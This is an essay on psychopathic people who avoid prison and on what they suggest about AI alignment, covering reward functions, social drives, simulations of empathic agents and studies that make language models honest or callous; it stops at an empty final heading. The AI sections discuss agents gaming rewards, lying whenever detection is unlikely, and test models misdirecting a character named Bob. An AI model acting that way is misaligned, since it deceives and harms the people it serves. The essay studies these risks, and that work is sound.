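The psychologist Cathy Widom looked for psychopathic people outside prison by advertising in a Boston counterculture newspaper. One version of the advertisement, quoted in *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath* (Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2014), asked for "charming, aggressive, carefree people who are impulsively irresponsible but are good at handling people". Widom reports in *Methodology for Studying Noninstitutionalized Psychopaths* (1977) that 23 men and five women took part. According to Smith and colleagues, 65% met the criteria for sociopathy, which here meant something close to psychopathy, and several had good jobs, such as business manager or investment banker.

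Many of them had been in trouble with the police, but courts had rarely convicted them, so they were successful mainly in the sense of escaping punishment. The advertisement also asked for impulsive people, so it was unlikely to attract anyone careful enough to hide what he was like.

More recent research also suggests that a clean record is a poor sign of good behaviour. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, a 2025 study, compared adults who had strong psychopathic traits with a control group. After adjustment for differences such as age and income, the psychopathic group had about 13 times the odds of having committed at least one crime, but only about three times the odds of having a conviction. These figures rely on self-reports, but they suggest that much of the difference between the groups does not appear in criminal records.

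### Stress and self-control

Ishikawa and colleagues (2001), in *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*, compared 13 psychopathic men without convictions, 16 with convictions, and a control group of 26 men, all from the community. Under emotional stress, the convicted men's hearts reacted less than the control group's, and the unconvicted men's hearts reacted more than those of either other group. The unconvicted men also did better on a card-sorting test that requires noticing when the rule has changed.

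This result challenges the low-fear theory. If psychopathic people who avoid conviction have strong bodily reactions to stress, weak reactions can't be necessary for psychopathy. Weak reactions may instead help to explain who gets caught. A man whose heart races when something is about to go wrong has a warning that may help him avoid arrest, without making him care more about his victims.

However, the groups were very small, so the study probably exaggerates any real difference. Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues (2020), in *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy*, point out that the study also had no group of convicted men who were not psychopathic, which would have helped show whether weak reactions are linked to conviction in general.

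Later findings don't clearly support the result. In *Associations between ANS activity and psychopathic traits*, participants either waited through a countdown to a blast of noise or gave a stressful speech. The links between psychopathic traits and bodily reactions varied with the task and the measure, but people with higher total scores on one questionnaire consistently had weaker heart-rate reactions to the countdown. Brooks and colleagues also describe a study of 101 university students, in which those with strong psychopathic traits had less emotional empathy and made riskier choices in a gambling game, much as psychopathic offenders had in earlier research. They did no worse on tests of intelligence and mental control. This fits the idea that psychopathic people in and out of prison have similar emotional problems.

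The unconvicted men in Ishikawa's study had also experienced more parental absence than either of the other groups, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a stable home had kept them out of trouble. This small study gives no support to Lykken's idea that upbringing largely determines whether a fearless child becomes a hero or a criminal.

Self-control is a more promising protective factor. Lasko and Chester (2021), in *What makes a "successful" psychopath?*, used seven years of data on 1,354 American adolescents who had committed serious offences. Impulse control and the ability to hold back aggression grew faster in those who started with stronger psychopathic traits. The pattern was stronger among those who reoffended less. Young (2020), in *"Successful" psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses*, adds that these traits were grandiosity and manipulativeness, and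 that the result was similar when the researchers measured success by school enrolment.

Success was a modest standard here, as all the participants had already committed a serious offence. Those who began with the worst self-control also had the most room to improve, and some would have scored closer to average the next time by chance alone. According to PsyPost's *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates successful from unsuccessful psychopaths* (2021), Lasko and Chester thought that the psychopathic adolescents might gain self-control faster than their peers but still end up with less of it. Participants rated their own self-control, and a manipulative teenager may learn over seven years which answers make a good impression.

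Some callous young people seem to have good self-control without first becoming offenders. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* identified a group with persistently high CU traits but few symptoms of conduct disorder. They were low in anxiety and rarely lashed out when provoked. The researchers suggest this could be a route to successful psychopathy. If the boy with the cupboard grew up like this, his teachers might never have reason to worry about him.

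### Managers and leaders

Many people first heard of successful psychopathy through research on business. In the best-known study, from 2010, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed managers and other corporate professionals with the PCL-R. Smith and colleagues report that people at work saw those with psychopathic traits as good communicators, strategic thinkers and innovators. But the same study linked psychopathy to poor management skills. Charm could explain this gap if it influenced people's opinions of someone more than it improved his work.

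*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled the research on psychopathy and leadership, covering 92 independent samples according to Medical Brief. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms reported that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective in the role, and that their employees strongly disliked them. Psychopathic tendencies helped men to become leaders, whereas women who had them received lower ratings as leaders.

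Landay and Harms thought that a moderate level of these tendencies might be best for a leader, which would fit the milder-form model. Vergauwe, Hofmans and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, tested all three models in two samples of leader-subordinate pairs (178 and 668 pairs). The leaders rated their own psychopathic traits, and the subordinates rated the leaders' performance and charisma. There was little sign that a moderate level was best or that other factors changed the effect of the traits. The subordinates' ratings depended on which psychopathic traits a leader had, as the different-mix model predicts.

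Persson and Lilienfeld's own survey of 591 people supports the same conclusion. Bolder people had higher social status, more disinhibited people had lower status, and meaner people had poorer personality functioning. Smith and colleagues describe a similar result from a study in which 121 biographers and other experts rated the personalities of 42 American presidents. Those rated as bolder also tended to get higher marks for their performance in office. Theodore Roosevelt was rated highest for boldness and his successor, William Howard Taft, lowest.

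These results may show only that confident people do well. Critics of the boldness model argue that boldness has little to do with psychopathy. Scientific American cites a study of more than 1,000 students in which meanness and disinhibition accounted for antisocial behaviour, while boldness was largely irrelevant. If the critics are right, a bold president with normal feelings for others isn't a successful psychopath. Christopher Patrick replies that boldness matters in combination with the other traits, because it helps a mean person charm and use people.

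The protective-factor model fits the evidence better when the outcome is crime. Sellbom, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the moderated-expression and differential configuration hypotheses*, found that meanness was more strongly linked to criminality in people who were also disinhibited or misused drugs or alcohol. So a callous person with good self-control may well stay out of court, though if he is promoted at work, his callousness probably isn't the reason.

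### What interviews, references and parole boards test

An employer usually learns about an applicant from an interview and a few references. An applicant who is asked how he would treat a struggling colleague can give an excellent answer if he knows what considerate people do, and psychopathic people generally know which acts others condemn. *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) also describes how some psychopathic features look like the qualities employers want in a leader. An interviewer can easily mistake grandiosity for vision or a lack of anxiety for calm judgement.

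References don't help much if the applicant chooses them. He can name a former boss whom he flattered and leave out the assistant he bullied. The assistant may never have complained either, because employees with an abusive boss often find another job instead of reporting him (Medical Xpress, 2018).

Making a good impression in an interview doesn't require unusual skill at reading people. People with more psychopathic traits do slightly worse than others on tests of theory of mind, but an interview is fairly predictable. The applicant knows that someone is judging him, what they hope to see and when it will end. Behaving well for that hour reveals very little about whether he cares about other people, because caring and callous applicants both have good reason to do it.

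Parole boards can see a person's criminal record and have more reason than employers to be suspicious. Yet *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) reported that psychopathic offenders in Canada were about 2.5 times as likely as others to obtain conditional release. The study used the files of 310 men in federal prisons, and the psychopathic men had committed more crimes, both violent and non-violent. Porter and colleagues had predicted the result because they expected psychopathic offenders to act convincingly at their hearings.

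Charm is a plausible explanation, but files can't show why a board was persuaded. Men with long criminal careers may also have had more sentences, and so more chances to apply. To separate these explanations, researchers would need recordings of the hearings, or boards that decided some cases without meeting the prisoner. If charm is responsible, psychopathic prisoners should lose their advantage when the board sees only the file.

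A Finnish study suggests that courts may have a similar problem. Brooks and colleagues report that Helinä Häkkänen-Nyholm and Robert Hare examined 546 homicide cases. Offenders with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to have their cases go to a higher court and to be convicted of a lesser offence. They showed less remorse and more often denied responsibility. Here, too, the researchers worked from files, so good lawyers or weak evidence might explain some of the lighter convictions.

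A better check would be how someone treats people who can do nothing for him. Landay recommends asking an employee's peers and subordinates as well as his supervisors before promoting him. Peers and subordinates see him when he is tired, annoyed or unaware that anyone important is watching. Their reports are imperfect, because a subordinate may fear or dislike him, but they cover months of ordinary behaviour rather than an hour of his best behaviour.

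### Why even a good test would mostly flag the wrong people

Suppose an employer replaced interviews with a psychological test. Of 1,000 applicants, 12 are psychopathic, matching the 1.2% estimate for the general population on the PCL-R. The test flags 80% of the psychopathic applicants (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the others (its specificity). This example is illustrative, and no existing test is known to be this accurate for job applicants.

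| | Psychopathic | Not psychopathic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.6 | 98.8 | 108.4 |
| Cleared | 2.4 | 889.2 | 891.6 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

The test flags about 108 people, of whom only about 10 are psychopathic, so a flagged applicant has roughly a 9% chance of being psychopathic. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would turn away about ten harmless people for each psychopathic one, and would still hire two or three of the 12 psychopathic applicants.

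The test does poorly among applicants because few of them are psychopathic. In a prison where 15.7% of the men were psychopathic, as in the North American reference sample, about 60% of those it flagged would be true cases. A test that works well on prisoners can therefore be misleading in an office, even if it is equally accurate in both places.

The employer could give a second test to the 108 people flagged. If it were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 44% of those who failed both would be psychopathic. But the two tests together would miss more than a third of the 12 psychopathic people. The tests' mistakes would probably overlap as well, since someone who can fake kindness on one questionnaire can usually do so on another. The assumed 80% sensitivity is also optimistic when a job depends on the answers.

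Still, a positive result raises the chance that an applicant is psychopathic from 1.2% to about 9%. That might justify a closer look at his record, but it would be a poor reason to refuse him the job.

### Whether the corporate psychopath is overstated

Estimates of how common psychopathy is in business often come from small samples. Popular books and articles often suggest that business is full of psychopathic people. Scientific American reports that in 2016 a British firm advertised for a "Psychopathic New Business Media Sales Executive Superstar" and claimed that one in five chief executives was a psychopath. Brooks and colleagues give a range of 4% to 20% for corporate settings. In one study of 55 people who worked in finance in New York, 7.3%, or four people, scored at least two standard deviations above a questionnaire's norm. If scores followed a bell curve, about one person in a group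 that size would score that high.

A comparison by Nathan Brooks shows how misleading such questionnaires can be. He used the same questionnaire and cut-off for each group and found high scores in 18.3% of a community sample, 11.7% of a business sample and 9.1% of a sample of offenders. Psychopathy is unlikely to be twice as common among ordinary people as among offenders, as these figures imply. More likely, the offenders played down their traits, the samples were unrepresentative, or the questionnaire measures something different from the PCL-R. Any of these would also cast doubt on the business figure.

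Psychopathy doesn't seem to make people better at their jobs either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits consistently did somewhat worse work. Cunha, Clegg and colleagues call the idea that dark traits benefit leaders bad management theory, and object to drawing general lessons from a few celebrated leaders who behaved badly. A ruthless founder may have succeeded despite being ruthless, and ruthless founders who failed rarely have biographies written about them.

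Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues take seriously the idea that these traits can bring success, but their review, *Successful Psychopathy*, describes the rigorous evidence for it as minimal. Newer questionnaires may not provide better evidence. *The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale* (Wallace, 2023) presents a scale that measures confidence and resistance to stress alongside CU traits. High scorers tended to do better at work, but this could be because confident, calm people do better, whether or not they are callous.

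The sceptics are therefore probably right that psychopathic executives are much rarer than people commonly believe. But even one callous executive can harm thousands of people. Researchers could also be missing the most successful cases, because someone who lies well and has never been caught could score low on both the questionnaires and the PCL-R.

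## The argument that a capable learner needs built-in concern for others

Some AI safety researchers are interested in callous people who hold down demanding jobs, because they bear on whether a clever enough machine would be kind without anyone having to plan for it. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI with brain-like learning algorithms safe, argues that concern for others doesn't come with intelligence. He points out that some sociopaths, his usual word for psychopathic people, are intelligent and competent, so a mind can be capable even if its social drives are weak.

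The evidence on psychopathy supports this modest claim. People with more psychopathic traits do slightly worse on theory of mind tests and somewhat worse at work, but these differences are much too small to suggest that competence requires concern for others. Psychopathic people usually have reduced concern rather than none, so they can't show how a mind without any would behave.

### What a reward function leaves out

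Byrnes is mainly worried about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. Byrnes thinks evolution gave the brain a reward function too, which makes pain bad, food good when a person is hungry, and some social experiences good or bad in themselves.

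Suppose a robot earns points for fetching a tablet that a child is holding. If nothing in the reward function concerns the child, the robot may still learn what frightens children, but only because fear can make them let go of things. The boy with the cupboard used his brother's fear in the same way.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that rewarding these agents for making people happy or penalising them for lying doesn't solve the problem, because they look for any means of raising their score. An agent rewarded for human happiness might forcibly drug people, and one punished for lying might learn only to avoid getting caught. If an agent gains 10 points from a lie and loses 100 if caught, it does best to lie whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 1%, but the agent still has no reason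 to be honest when nobody can check.

Byrnes cites the experience of people who have built such agents and a 2020 DeepMind article on "specification gaming", in which a system meets the literal terms of its task without doing what its designers wanted. Such cases are good evidence that agents exploit badly written rewards but weaker evidence about agents that understand what their designers meant, though understanding alone wouldn't make an agent care.

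### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Byrnes thinks most people's brains also reward them for how other people feel, and that this keeps them from being ruthless. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides these rewards into four kinds, according to whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
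|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. This resembles Blair's idea that other people's distress is unpleasant, and it has the same weakness, because a person can stop the bad feeling by looking away instead of helping. Byrnes adds that people can persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or really doing fine. He thinks people often help anyway partly because of approval reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being someone others would admire for being compassionate.

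Approval reward is strongest when you and a friend are paying attention to each other. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), it then spreads to situations where you only imagine what the friend would think. Byrnes uses this to explain why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

An ordinary reward signal would not have this effect. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following the rules, Byrnes expects that the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them. Human approval reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as to what happens. Byrnes points out that if only the sight of a spider felt bad, you could stop the feeling by closing your eyes, so it helps if the thought of a nearby spider feels bad too. Similarly, a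 boy who felt bad at the thought of his brother's fear couldn't end the feeling just by shutting the cupboard door.

Byrnes suspects that psychopathic people have weak social rewards because their bodies react weakly. In his model, bodily arousal multiplies social rewards but not others, such as the reward of eating when hungry, so a person with little arousal would want food as much as anyone but care much less about people. The evidence for this is mixed. Lorber's review found low skin conductance in psychopathy, but the twins and triplets who sweated less before a loud noise were hardly any meaner. Adults with more psychopathic traits also told Foulkes and colleagues that they enjoyed admiration about as much as other people did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they find approval less rewarding. The brain circuit Byrnes proposes is also hypothetical.

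Sympathy reward alone could make a machine dangerous. It concerns how people feel, so it gives some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually stops people from doing such things, but nobody yet knows how to write it into an AI's reward function. He also worries that approval reward might restrain a very powerful AI only while there was some chance of getting caught. He tentatively thinks that pride in being honest or helpful could persist even with no chance of getting caught, but only if designers got the details right.

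### Why a loving home would not be enough

Byrnes thinks good values require both the right innate social drives and the right experience. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, part of a series he began in 2022, he compares the popular suggestion of raising an AI in a loving human family to raising a wolf or chimpanzee at home, which sometimes ends with the animal badly injuring someone.

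Callous children from ordinary homes are some of the best human evidence for this view, because their siblings received similar care and became considerate. But the adoption study also fits the other half of Byrnes's formula, since praise from adoptive mothers seemed to offset the inherited risk.

Byrnes expects the effects of an AI's upbringing to fade as it learns from the world, much as grown children who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them. He makes an exception for an AI that acts irreversibly, or rewrites itself, before later experience can change its values.

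### Making perspective-taking compulsory

A 2022 forum post on computational signatures of psychopathy proposed a different remedy. Its author traced the callous side of psychopathy mainly to a lack of automatic perspective-taking, citing the dot-counting study of prisoners. The author traced the antisocial side mainly to poor learning from punishment, citing the task with winning and losing numbers. The author therefore recommended that an AI should always have to predict how its actions would affect others and take those predictions into account, and that it should be able to learn robustly from punishment.

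Both experiments are weak evidence. People may respond to the figure in the dot-counting task much as they would to an arrow, and psychopathic prisoners learned normally from losses when avoiding them was their only goal.

Predicting others' feelings also doesn't make an agent kind. Suppose the boy could either ask his brother for the tablet or shut him in the cupboard. Asking is worth 2 points to the boy on average, because his brother often refuses. The cupboard is worth 5 points to the boy and −10 to his brother. If the boy gives his brother's feelings a weight of *w*, asking scores 2 and the cupboard scores 5 − 10*w*, so asking scores higher only if *w* is above 0.3. With a weight of zero he chooses the cupboard, however accurately he predicts his brother's terror. The 2022 proposal requires the AI to combine its predictions with its own goals, but how kindly it acts depends almost entirely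 on the weight it gives those predictions.

The advice about punishment has a similar problem. Most reinforcement learning programs treat a punishment as a low number on the same scale as rewards, so they can already learn from it. But they may learn only to avoid the punishment, as in the example of lying.

In a reply in the comments, Byrnes raised the possibility that psychopathic people's brains aren't broken and that they just find different things rewarding and unpleasant. He wrote that if most people like scary films and he doesn't, that doesn't mean he has a deficit. Those who kept pressing the losing numbers might have been having fun as well as trying to win points, and people who don't enjoy thinking about others' feelings might never make a habit of it.

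The suggestion about fun is hard to test after the fact, but the broader point fits the treatment trials, in which callous children's behaviour improved while their CU traits hardly changed. Byrnes predicted that a psychopathic person raised in a community run entirely on rewards would still be psychopathic, and the trials give this some support. If he is right, better perspective-taking or stronger punishment would not address the cause, and designers should work on what the AI finds rewarding.

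### Pursuing outcomes or imitating people

Most of today's best-known AI systems are language models, which began by learning to predict human writing. They are often helpful and considerate, and optimists treat this as evidence that a capable AI needn't be ruthless. Byrnes's February 2026 essay tries to explain why language models behave this way and why he doesn't expect it to last.

An AI couldn't found and run innovative companies for years by choosing actions at random, so it would need some way to find actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two methods are practical. One is to want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism and considers ruthless by default. The other is to imitate skilled people, which isn't ruthless by default because most of the people an AI copies aren't ruthless.

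If language models continue to rely on imitation, Byrnes thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and developers will eventually turn to a different kind of AI that pursues outcomes. If developers do find a way to push language models that far, he thinks it will be by making the models pursue outcomes. In both cases, he expects a ruthless superintelligence unless someone first invents a way to prevent it.

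One reply is that language models, by imitating people, have absorbed human concern along with human knowledge. Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, but other pessimists think this behaviour is fake or will break down as the models improve. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (Byrnes, 2026) raises objections both to the pessimists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and to the people who focus on language models.

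Human writing also contains plenty of callousness for a model to imitate. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, reports that language models sometimes suggest actions many users would consider amoral. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, made a model callous without weakening its cognitive empathy. A model can therefore learn concern for others by imitation, but this doesn't guarantee that it will act on that concern.

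A commenter on the February essay raised what seems to be the best objection, that reinforcement learning might turn a language model into an agent that pursues outcomes but keeps the human-like goals it learned by imitation. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humanity has made, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argued that only a test based on outcomes would work for that long, and that such a test would gradually dilute what the models had learned from people. This may be right, but it doesn't show that the dilution would remove their concern for others before they became extremely capable.

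### What AI's mathematical proofs show about imitation

Mathematics offers a partial test of Byrnes's claim about the limits of imitation. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February challenge in which AI models had a week to attempt ten research questions that were unlikely to be in their training data, and solved some of them. In May, Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that a year earlier people had thought language models might never get beyond their training data.

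The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model, asked to try to prove the hypothesis, had instead increased the share of these points known to satisfy it.

These results count against the idea that language models can only repeat what people already know. Byrnes accepts that the models can go a little beyond their training data, so the results don't refute him. He doubts that they could create whole new fields and keep building on them, as the models in his sealed world would have to. Nobody has run that test.

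It is unclear how much of this mathematical ability came from reinforcement learning. In his February essay, Byrnes credited language models' abilities almost entirely to their initial training on human text, and cited three 2025 papers that play down the role of reinforcement learning. A commenter objected that developers were using more and more of it, so those papers might soon be out of date. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because software can automatically check formal proofs and reward correct ones.

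If the ability came mostly from imitation, the safer of his two methods can produce new mathematics, though new mathematics is still less than the open-ended progress he has in mind. If it came mostly from reinforcement learning, his distinction between the two methods still holds, but he was wrong about where language models get their abilities, because they already draw on the method he considers dangerous.

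The August result also shows how the two methods can mix. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches. It was searching for something that worked, even if each idea drew heavily on human writing. But searching ruthlessly for a proof harms nobody, and Byrnes is happy for AI to play chess or design chips that way. We can therefore learn from the proofs how capable these systems are, but not whether they would treat people ruthlessly.

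### Whether kindness can grow from simple rewards

In 2022, the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope offered a more hopeful account, called shard theory. They argued that genes can't directly give a child values such as honesty, because the child's brain must first learn what honesty is. Genes supply simpler rewards, and values develop from these through experience. Suppose a toddler hands her father a toy, and he smiles and picks her up. If that feels good, it strengthens whatever thought led her to share. After many such moments, she may want to share even when nobody will smile at her.

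On this view, an AI trained with rewards won't necessarily want rewards. If it was thinking about helping someone when the reward came, it might come to value helping. Byrnes includes shard theory among the explanations he finds wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying. He agrees that people learn their desires from rewards, but thinks a desire lasts only while it predicts reward. The toddler's wish to share would therefore fade unless something, such as approval reward, kept making it feel good.

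The existence of callous children doesn't settle this dispute. Some of them had affectionate parents and plenty of chances to share, so ordinary experience evidently isn't always enough to instil concern for others. But a defender of shard theory can say that these children found smiles and hugs less rewarding, which is close to the view that they lack affiliation. Byrnes and shard theorists would then both trace the problem to the child's innate rewards, but they would still disagree about how specific those rewards have to be and whether a value can outlast them.

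### One kind of human brain

The broadest objection to these arguments is that psychopathy is one variation on the human brain. Psychopathic people have human bodies, grow up among other people, and enjoy food, money and admiration. An AI might share none of this. It could also lack concern for others without being grandiose, easily bored or cruel, so calling it a sociopath may suggest motives it doesn't have.

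Byrnes accepts much of this. He writes that AI algorithms differ from one another far more than people do. He expects even an AI given human social drives to fall well outside the normal human range, because it probably wouldn't have a human body or childhood and its designers would probably copy the drives imperfectly. The designers therefore couldn't assume that drives which make most people kind would also make the AI kind.

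The objection also weakens the optimists' case, which relies on the observation that few of the capable minds we know, whether people or language models, are ruthless. Language models learned from people, so the two groups are not independent examples. An AI that learned mainly by pursuing outcomes would have neither human social drives nor the same reason to imitate people who have them.

Psychopathic people are a counterexample to the idea that intelligence always brings concern for others, but their existence doesn't show how likely an AI is to lack that concern. Byrnes's prediction that an AI will lack it by default depends on how reinforcement learning works, so the existence of psychopathic people neither strengthens nor weakens it.

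## Experiments with artificial agents that register others' states

Researchers write a simple program's reward function, so they can switch off something like affective empathy, leave the rest of the program unchanged and observe the effect, which they cannot do with a child. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used this approach to test whether an agent that knows its partner is hungry will share food. Their work draws on a 2023 proposal by Christov-Moore and colleagues to give machines something like a vulnerable body.

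### Two agents and one supply of food

The simulation imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has the food, and its partner can't do anything. Each agent is either fed or hungry, which are only the two values of a variable. On each turn the possessor eats the food or passes it. Whoever gets the food is then fed. A fed agent that gets none has a 10% chance of going hungry, and a hungry one stays hungry. The game ends if either agent stays hungry for ten turns in a row.

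The possessor learns by reinforcement to keep a number called its drive as low as possible. Yoshida and Man trained four versions, 20 times each.

| Version | Can it see whether the partner is hungry? | Does the partner's hunger raise its own drive? | Did it learn to share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes, often without need |
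| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly when the partner was hungry |

The possessor's drive is D = D_self + *w* × D_partner, where D_self and D_partner are each 0.05 when that agent is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. The weight *w* is 0.5 in the two versions with affective empathy and 0 in the others.

Suppose the possessor is fed and its partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, its own part stays at 0.05 and the partner's stays at 3.00. If it passes the food, the partner's part drops to 0.05, but its own rises to 0.35 on average because it then has a 10% chance of going hungry. With a weight of 0, only the possessor's own part counts, so eating is better (0.05 against 0.35). With a weight of 0.5, eating gives 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55 and passing gives about 0.37, so passing is better.

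Looking one turn ahead, passing is better whenever *w* is above 0.1, the risk of going hungry. A possessor with a weight of 0.5 is therefore helpful, but it still feeds itself first if both agents are hungry, since eating gives 1.55 and passing 3.02.

Before running the simulation, Yoshida and Man had worked out that an agent with a weight of 0 always does best by eating, so the failure of cognitive empathy here follows almost directly from the arithmetic.

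In a more complicated version, two agents moved around a field, collected food and could feed each other. An agent that ran very low on energy, or had a rare accident, couldn't move until the other fed it. Mutual help could therefore have benefited both, but agents without affective empathy still didn't learn to help.

In these experiments the program gave the agents their partner's true state. In another, the possessor had to infer it from an "expression", five numbers that the program computed from an agent's state using the same fixed rule for every agent. The possessor learned to infer its own state from its own expressions, then applied the same method to its partner's. In a version where the possessor had to carry food along a line to the partner, pairs survived for about 350 turns with cognitive empathy alone and about 2,100 to 2,800 with affective empathy. Even possessors that had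 not learned to read expressions kept their partners alive for well over 1,000 turns if their drive included the partner's apparent hunger. Yoshida and Man could not fully explain this result.

### What the designers built in

Yoshida and Man fixed the weight on the other agent's welfare at 0.5, so the agents did not learn to care through experience. Byrnes thinks designers must include others' welfare in the reward function, and the simulation shows how an agent behaves once they have. It does not show how an agent could acquire such concern by learning.

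The possessor couldn't stop its partner's hunger from raising its own drive, whereas a boy can put on headphones when his brother cries. It also couldn't deceive itself that a hungry partner was fed. That mistake would have lowered its drive, but its training didn't reward it, because the possessor learned to read expressions by checking its guesses against its own true state. The partners couldn't hide or exaggerate their hunger, as real ones might.

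It is less clear that a machine needs a vulnerable body. Crable quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who thinks an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself. In this simulation, the weight on the partner's hunger has that effect. A possessor that never got hungry but put any positive weight on its partner's hunger would have even less reason to keep the food. The possessor's own hunger helped only in the expression experiment, where it provided examples to learn from.

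### Giving language models empathy tests

No one can directly measure how much weight a language model gives to other people's welfare, so some researchers have given models psychological tests designed for people. For *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested 11 models in 2024, all of them now old. The best three got perfect scores on stories about white lies, double bluffs and the like, though the people they outscored were children. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 80% on a harder test of which emotion a situation would cause, compared with 71% for Australian psychology students, but it did worse than people at recognising fear from photographs of eyes (50% against 67%).

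Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people rate how often statements about their feelings for others are true of them. Psychology undergraduates averaged about 45 out of 64. GPT-4o scored 14, and five other models scored 0.

These scores are too low to come from models simply denying that they have feelings. Half of the questionnaire's 16 statements describe indifference and are scored in reverse, so a model that answered "never" to everything would get 32. To score 0, it would have to claim to be always indifferent and never sympathetic. More likely, some models declined to answer and got no points.

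Even a properly completed questionnaire would mainly show how a model describes itself, which depends partly on how its developers trained it to talk about feelings. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to claim sympathy, without making it treat anyone better. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-reports are a doubtful measure of affective empathy even in people.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, examined a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed descriptions of emotional situations. A simple classifier given the model's internal activity correctly identified which of ten emotions a description expressed in 64% of cases, compared with 55% for a classifier given only the words. The model therefore had some information about emotions beyond the vocabulary, but it is unknown whether it used that information in its replies.

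Bollepally and colleagues found that model replies matched the user's emotion less closely than the user's own message did in 77% of cases, with the largest drop for fury. The weaker match is not a sign of coldness, since a furious reply rarely helps a furious person. They define affective empathy as responding appropriately to someone's emotion, whether or not the responder feels anything. A con artist who says something soothing has affective empathy by that definition, so the results can't show whether a model has any concern for the user.

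### Making models more honest or more callous

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, drew on research in which psychopathic people's brains responded less similarly to their own pain and other people's. They gave language models pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were about the model or a man called Bob, then adjusted each model to make its internal activity more similar for the two.

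The test scenario gives the model the goal of stealing a valuable object, and Bob, a burglar, asks which room the object is in. Before training, the smallest of three models misdirected Bob 74% of the time and the other two always did. Asking them to be honest made practically no difference. After training, the smallest model misdirected him 17% of the time and the other two 9% and 3%. The models could still usually identify where Bob believed an object was, so they had not simply confused themselves with him.

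The two larger models also became honest in a treasure hunt and an escape-room puzzle. The smallest model still deceived its rival in almost every treasure hunt and in 59% of the escape-room trials. The training sentences closely resembled the main test. They were about which room the model would recommend to itself or to Bob, so training it to give similar answers in both cases also trained it to tell Bob the truth.

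Honesty isn't the same as concern, since a considerate person might lie to a burglar. The brain research behind the method is also weak, as Meffert's and Decety's conflicting results show.

By 2026 researchers were also deliberately making language models callous to study how callousness develops. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first gave 318 people personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, and games involving risk and deception. They identified a tendency to feel good when others suffer as a link between psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative disposition). They then trained language models on a few dozen questionnaire items, which shifted the models' behaviour well beyond those items, in ways that resembled the behaviour of people with these traits.

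A model's considerate behaviour can therefore be easy to undo, but the resemblance to people doesn't mean that models have the same underlying problem. A model that has learned from human writing, including callous writing, may need only a hint about which character to imitate. Lulla told Crable that strongly kind prompts, by contrast, left models "just kind of neutral". Released models have usually already been trained to be considerate, so they may have had less room to become kinder.

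### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

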